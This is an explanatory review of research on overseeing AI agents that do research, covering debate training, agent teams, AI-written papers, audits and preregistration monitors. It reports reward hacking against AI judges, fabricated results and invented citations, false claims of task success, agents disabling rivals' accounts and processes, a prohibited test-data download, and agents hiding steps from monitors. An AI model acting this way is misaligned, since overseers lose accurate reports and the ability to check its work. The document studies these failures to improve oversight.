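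Debate may be more useful in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers, and its accuracy fell as training continued. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy then held up. Training with an automatic answer checker reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using the checker.

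The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing increasingly long critiques, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words. The limit kept the game balanced but left less room to explain a subtle error.

The judge's ability matters too. Elasky and Nakasako first found that debate did worse than a single adviser in 11 of 16 conditions, because judges tended to accept plausible arguments when both debaters were wrong. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later found an improvement, but only when the judge was capable enough.

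Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, ran the first complete test of prover–estimator debate. They trained small, one-billion-parameter language models on questions about long texts. The models did not become more truthful, and they settled on strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory and the way models learn, and think the small scale is not the only cause. Their experiment can't really separate the effect of this mismatch from that of scale. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability, so a more capable model might behave quite differently.

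*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out four things people would need to show before relying on debate to stop an AI research agent from falsifying results. The agent must have become good at debate, skill at debate must make it mostly honest, it must stay honest in use, and the setting must tolerate some errors. The experiments provide some evidence about the second condition, mostly from questions with known answers, but much less about long research projects.

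### Parts with exact interfaces

Splitting works best when the parts have exact interfaces, meaning that people can write down everything one part needs from another precisely enough to check it without seeing the rest. The Lean statement of Ben's lemma and the number k₀ in Polymath8 were such interfaces. If the interface is right, any error lies inside one of the parts, and whoever checks that part has a fair chance of finding it.

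Judging evidence is different, because an error can lie in how the parts relate. Li and colleagues mention an agent that calculates hundreds of statistics for different groups of people and reports the most surprising one. Suppose it tests a useless treatment in 200 groups. At the usual 5% threshold, about ten will appear to show an effect by chance. One reviewer can confirm that the data are genuine, another that the code is correct and a third that the reported number matches the output. All three can be right even though the conclusion is wrong, because finding the mistake requires knowing about the other 199 tests.

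Barnes and Christiano encountered a similar problem when debaters made true statements that together gave a false impression. They added a question to every round about which answer was better given everything both sides had said. Debaters also changed what they meant by a word from one round to the next. For AI debaters, the solution was to save a copy of the model when it made a statement, so the opponent could later ask the copy what it had meant. Lean makes the saved copies unnecessary because a formal statement has a fixed meaning. The added question is harder to replace, and it requires a judge to consider the parts together, which is some of the work that splitting was meant to avoid.

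Choosing a research question is even harder to divide. When Hales rebuilt his proof around Marchal's idea, he had to weigh the work he would lose against a simpler argument that might not succeed. Separate agents could have estimated the length of each proof or looked for gaps, but someone would still have had to compare the two plans as wholes.

Many projects include some work that can be checked in parts and some that has to be checked as a whole. In a drug trial, an overseer can give the statistical code and the data checks to separate reviewers, each with an exact specification. But whoever decides whether the trial supports its conclusion needs to see the original plan and every analysis the agents ran, including the ones they left out of the paper.

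## AI agents doing research without a proof checker: what experiments show

When an agent formalizes a theorem, a mistake usually only wastes time, because the kernel rejects the faulty proof. When agents write software or run experiments, a mistake can end up in the finished work unless another agent or a person notices it. Recent studies have measured how often this happens and tested some of the remedies that proof projects use.

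### Why teams of agents checked less

A team of agents can do worse than a single agent even if every member is a copy of the same model. *CooperBench* (2026) reports that cooperating coding agents performed much worse than one agent with the same total workload. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that teams could also behave less safely (*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*). Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for the cause (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026).

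In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost $108,000, more than the total budget of $100,000. The agents had to decide which goal to give up, and the safety score was the share of sepsis cases their program caught.

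In the first task, either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent split it into eight modules and gave each to a coder. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, scored 59 percentage points lower than Mythos Preview working alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A team's performance on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict its performance on another.

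An AI model then read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real patient data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. Those that did discover this were less likely to fix it, and some treated the problem as another agent's responsibility. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The model had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

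Several obvious remedies helped only a little or inconsistently. A group chat helped the two strongest models somewhat in the sepsis task. Requiring a reviewer to approve each module did not reliably help, whether the reviewer was the manager, another coder or an extra agent. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, or telling every coder that they were personally responsible for it, made little difference.

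In the best remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing the work and named one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on all five models in the sepsis task and on four of the five in the news task. In the sepsis task, the lead alone worked well on three models. The specification alone helped only modestly. It did not make agents test more, so it probably helped by making them more cautious within their own modules.

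The safety score does not count mistakes, so a program that treated every patient would get a perfect score. The teams had therefore partly just chosen a different compromise. The finding about testing is more useful for research. Eight reviewers can each approve a correct module while nobody runs the whole program. Meta's textbook agents had a similar problem when they found counterexamples to false lemmas but nobody took responsibility for the faulty definition behind them.

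### Evidence that does not reach the group

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents had more freedom to organize themselves. The agents did well at finding security flaws, a task where one agent's failure does not affect another's work. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents searched 15 open-source projects, reviewed one another's findings on a shared forum, and submitted them to a separate agent for a final decision. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

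The comparison overstates the group's advantage, because about half of its discoveries were outside the areas that the independent agents had been told to search. Within those areas, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. The group also missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so its very long list of findings was still far from complete.

Agents had more trouble when their work had to fit together. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build an online fantasy game. In the largest teams, Opus 4.6 agents opened 980 pull requests but left most unmerged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their work. All the games were bad. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Having a leader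 therefore doesn't always fix poor coordination, though the safety lead in the sepsis task had a much more specific job than a chief executive.

Copies of a model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name. The shared name is harmless, but copies may also share blind spots, which would limit how much a second reviewer from the same model adds.

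Another experiment tested whether agents could combine what they knew. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. They all know the same three facts in favour of candidate A, and each knows a different fact in favour of B. Together they have four facts for B and three for A, but each agent starts with three for A and one for B. To choose correctly, they have to share what only they know and take one another's information seriously. Anthropic ran 400 trials of this general kind with each model. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right in about 85% of trials. Groups of the other models did worse than a coin toss, choosing correctly in only 17% to 36% of trials.

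This matters for research because often only one agent notices an unwelcome result at first. On Prove2Me, an agent with a valid counterexample could overrule everyone else because Lean would confirm the counterexample. But an agent that finds a problem in an experiment has to persuade the others, and these groups were mostly bad at changing their minds.

Agents can also work against each other if people give them conflicting instructions. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, but did not tell them about one another. The agents assumed their rivals were interfering on purpose. They locked one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes. Mythos 5 agents agreed to a truce in 98% of runs, but most conflicts between Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents ended by force or never ended. A shared list of assigned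 tasks, like the Equational Theories Project's board, would have shown the conflict before any agent started.

### Twice as much code to review

People may not have time to do the checks that agents skip. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a software company and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. They reached the target in the tenth month, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

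The total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company kept up mainly by using AI to review the code:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
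| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. If AI had caused many changes that broke the product immediately, developers would probably have reversed more of them, so this is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

The reversal rate is much weaker evidence about errors that people missed. Developers reverse a change only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo it rather than write a fix. Suppose 30 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and developers notice 20 of the faults and reverse 10 of those changes. The reversal rate is 1%. Later, 120 of 2,000 changes are faulty, and developers notice only 40 of the faults and reverse 20 of those changes. The rate is still 1%, but the number of unnoticed faults has risen from 10 to 80.

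He and colleagues accept that reversals miss many defects. They also found no sign that developers were unusually likely to open a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code, but they could not tell whether a fix concerned the same files. The measure would be even weaker for research, because a wrong number in a paper can go unnoticed for years if nobody builds on it, whereas customers use software every day and complain when it breaks.

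Human review is declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI. People other than the author still reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, but the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers wrote less than half as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024, even on code without detectable AI use. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers said they used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and 25% used it to decide which changes needed their attention. Interviews suggested that developers turned to AI review because the volume of code was growing.

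### Papers that agents wrote on their own

In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a system that wrote 166 papers about AI in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each. Separate agents proposed hypotheses, planned the work, ran experiments and wrote the papers. Another agent reviewed the experiment plans, and the system checked the numbers in each manuscript against the saved results.

Volunteers then wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers, with access to the code, logs and raw data. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 meant acceptance, the papers averaged 3.2. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. Reviewers flagged integrity problems in 39 papers. The errors they found had all passed the system's own checks. They reported faulty experimental designs, such as unfair comparisons, in 23% of reviews and contradictory numbers in 13%. Methods missing from the code, fabricated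 results and invented citations were more serious faults, and each came up in 6% to 8% of reviews.

Error rates depend heavily on the agent. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial agents the same 13 computer science topics and collected 39 papers from each. Two of the researchers inspected every paper and its files. AI reviewers also scored each paper, first from the manuscript alone and then with the code and logs.

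| | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper contradicts its own files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Invented or inaccurate references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Too little experimental evidence | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing | 21% | 18% | 33% |
| Score from the manuscript alone | 4.9 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.5 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

Codex was the most honest, partly because it attempted less. It planned about six experiments per paper, compared with 11 for Claude Code and 13 for Kimi Code, and it often presented its papers as pilot studies. None of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Still, the differences between agents are a good reason to measure each one separately.

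### What a reviewer needs to see

The AI reviewer that read only manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45, close to the 5.59 it gave human-written papers accepted by a leading conference. But it gave rejected human-written papers an average of 5.34, so it could hardly tell good human work from bad. Human reviewers gave the accepted papers an average of 6.5 and the rejected ones 5.0. The AI reviewer gave the FARS papers an average of 5.0, well above the 3.2 they got from the volunteers.

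*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes an audit by Luo and colleagues of research with hidden faults in its methods. The audit's accuracy was 53.7% with the manuscripts alone, little better than guessing, and 81.5% with files from the research process.

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *DiscoveryAgent*. Their research system saves every query, result and version of its code in an organized record. They took 50 claims from one of its projects, falsified 25 to make the results look better, and asked a separate AI auditor to find the false ones. The auditor scored 0.965 with the record and 0.268 with only the report, where a score of 1 means it found every false claim and flagged no true ones.

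How the record was organized also mattered. The same auditing model did worse on the files of two other research systems, even though those files usually contained the evidence. In one case, a report gave data coverage as 59% when it was actually 44%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the summary referred to another file for the true value.

A small trial suggests that such auditors can help human reviewers. Eight reviewers each had an hour to find planted errors in a paper. The four who had only the paper and code found an average of 0.25, while the four who also had an audit agent and the full record found an average of 3.5. The second group reported 33 findings, of which 14 matched a planted error. The other 19 could be false alarms or real errors that nobody had planted. With four people in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

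Human reviewers had never been very good at finding errors in papers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes earlier trials with planted errors. In one, 221 reviewers for a medical journal found an average of two of the eight errors. In another, 68% of 203 reviewers failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

AI reviewers can do much better when an error is visible in the text. The best system found 71 of 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, and the worst found 30 (Litvak, 2026, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*). Together the systems found 93, because they often missed different errors. This is a reason to use several models rather than several copies of one. But Litvak did not measure false alarms, which a person would also have to sort through.

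Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions that Litvak had made by deleting information from a paper. In a similar result from Queen and colleagues, a report made a claim without warning that the researchers had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits of the claim missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. A paper can read well without an important warning, whereas Lean would reject a proof with a missing step. To find such omissions, reviewers need a list of everything the agents did.

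*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study of 72 student projects in which AI reviewers reliably caught problems with code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context. People with little time could therefore leave much of the technical checking to agents and concentrate on what the results mean.

### Running the experiment again

Agents' reports of their own success need to be verified. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes one agent that claimed to have completed all eight of its tasks when none of its results had been verified. The discrepancy disappeared only when the software required verification before accepting a claim.

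Rerunning the code is a stronger test, but it can confirm a misleading result. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 96 repositories of research by AI agents and found that 28 contained claims that their code did not support. In eight repositories, the reported numbers could be reproduced even though the paper's description of the code was wrong. Suppose a paper states that the test answers were kept out of a model's training data, but the code included them. Anyone who reruns the code will get the same high score. Someone still has to compare the code with the claim, as with a statement error in Lean.

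Queen and colleagues' system downloaded test data for a protein-prediction task, although its instructions prohibited this. An audit agent traced the download to a particular round. The team restored the version saved at the end of round 5, blocked such downloads, and repeated the work from round 6. Without the saved versions, they would probably have had to discard the whole project.

### Writing the method down first

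In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents had to do something similar to preregistration, in which scientists record their method before seeing any results so that they cannot quietly change it afterwards.

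Each agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, began by writing a short paper that described its method but gave no results. One monitor checked the code for prohibited shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if they differed or if the paper left out an important detail. The system then froze the paper and trained the model. A separate program scored the model, and the agent posted the result, with the code, on a shared forum. If an agent edited its code after approval, it had to get approval again.

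Freezing a method does not stop agents from trying many methods and reporting the luckiest. The agents produced about 150 scored methods for each kind of behaviour, so the researchers kept one test hidden from them. The agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this test for all ten kinds of behaviour, which is very unlikely to happen by luck alone.

The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven behaviours for which the researchers had submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

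Monitoring detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, while others wrote training data that imitated the test or hid a prohibited step from the monitor. The true rate could be higher, since the monitor that approved the code used the same model as the agents and may have overlooked the same problems.

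Agents sometimes report their own shortcuts. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving research agent, reports four incidents in which agents exploited the scoring rules. In two of them, the agents described the exploit in their notes before the operator noticed it in the scores. Reading the notes takes little effort, but it would not have revealed the other two. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that AI models are becoming harder to monitor.

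### Research without a clear test

In the study by Chen and colleagues, methods were judged by tests that people had chosen in advance. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more worried about tasks where people's judgement is unreliable. An agent might, for instance, have to combine hundreds of experiments into an estimate of whether a new AI model is safe. The estimate could be wrong even if every experiment were sound, because the experiments might share a false assumption. For example, a model might pass several safety tests because it recognizes that they are tests.

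Errors in AI-run research could be harder to find than human errors for several reasons. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

The experiments support parts of this argument. Reviewers rated the presentation of the FARS papers above their soundness, and agents running the same model often made identical choices. But many errors in AI-written papers were easy to confirm once somebody opened the files. Bowkis and colleagues agree that people can still catch many current errors fairly easily, but they worry about harder tasks and more capable agents. Experiments with planted errors cannot settle whether they are right to worry, because the people who plant an error already know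 what is wrong.
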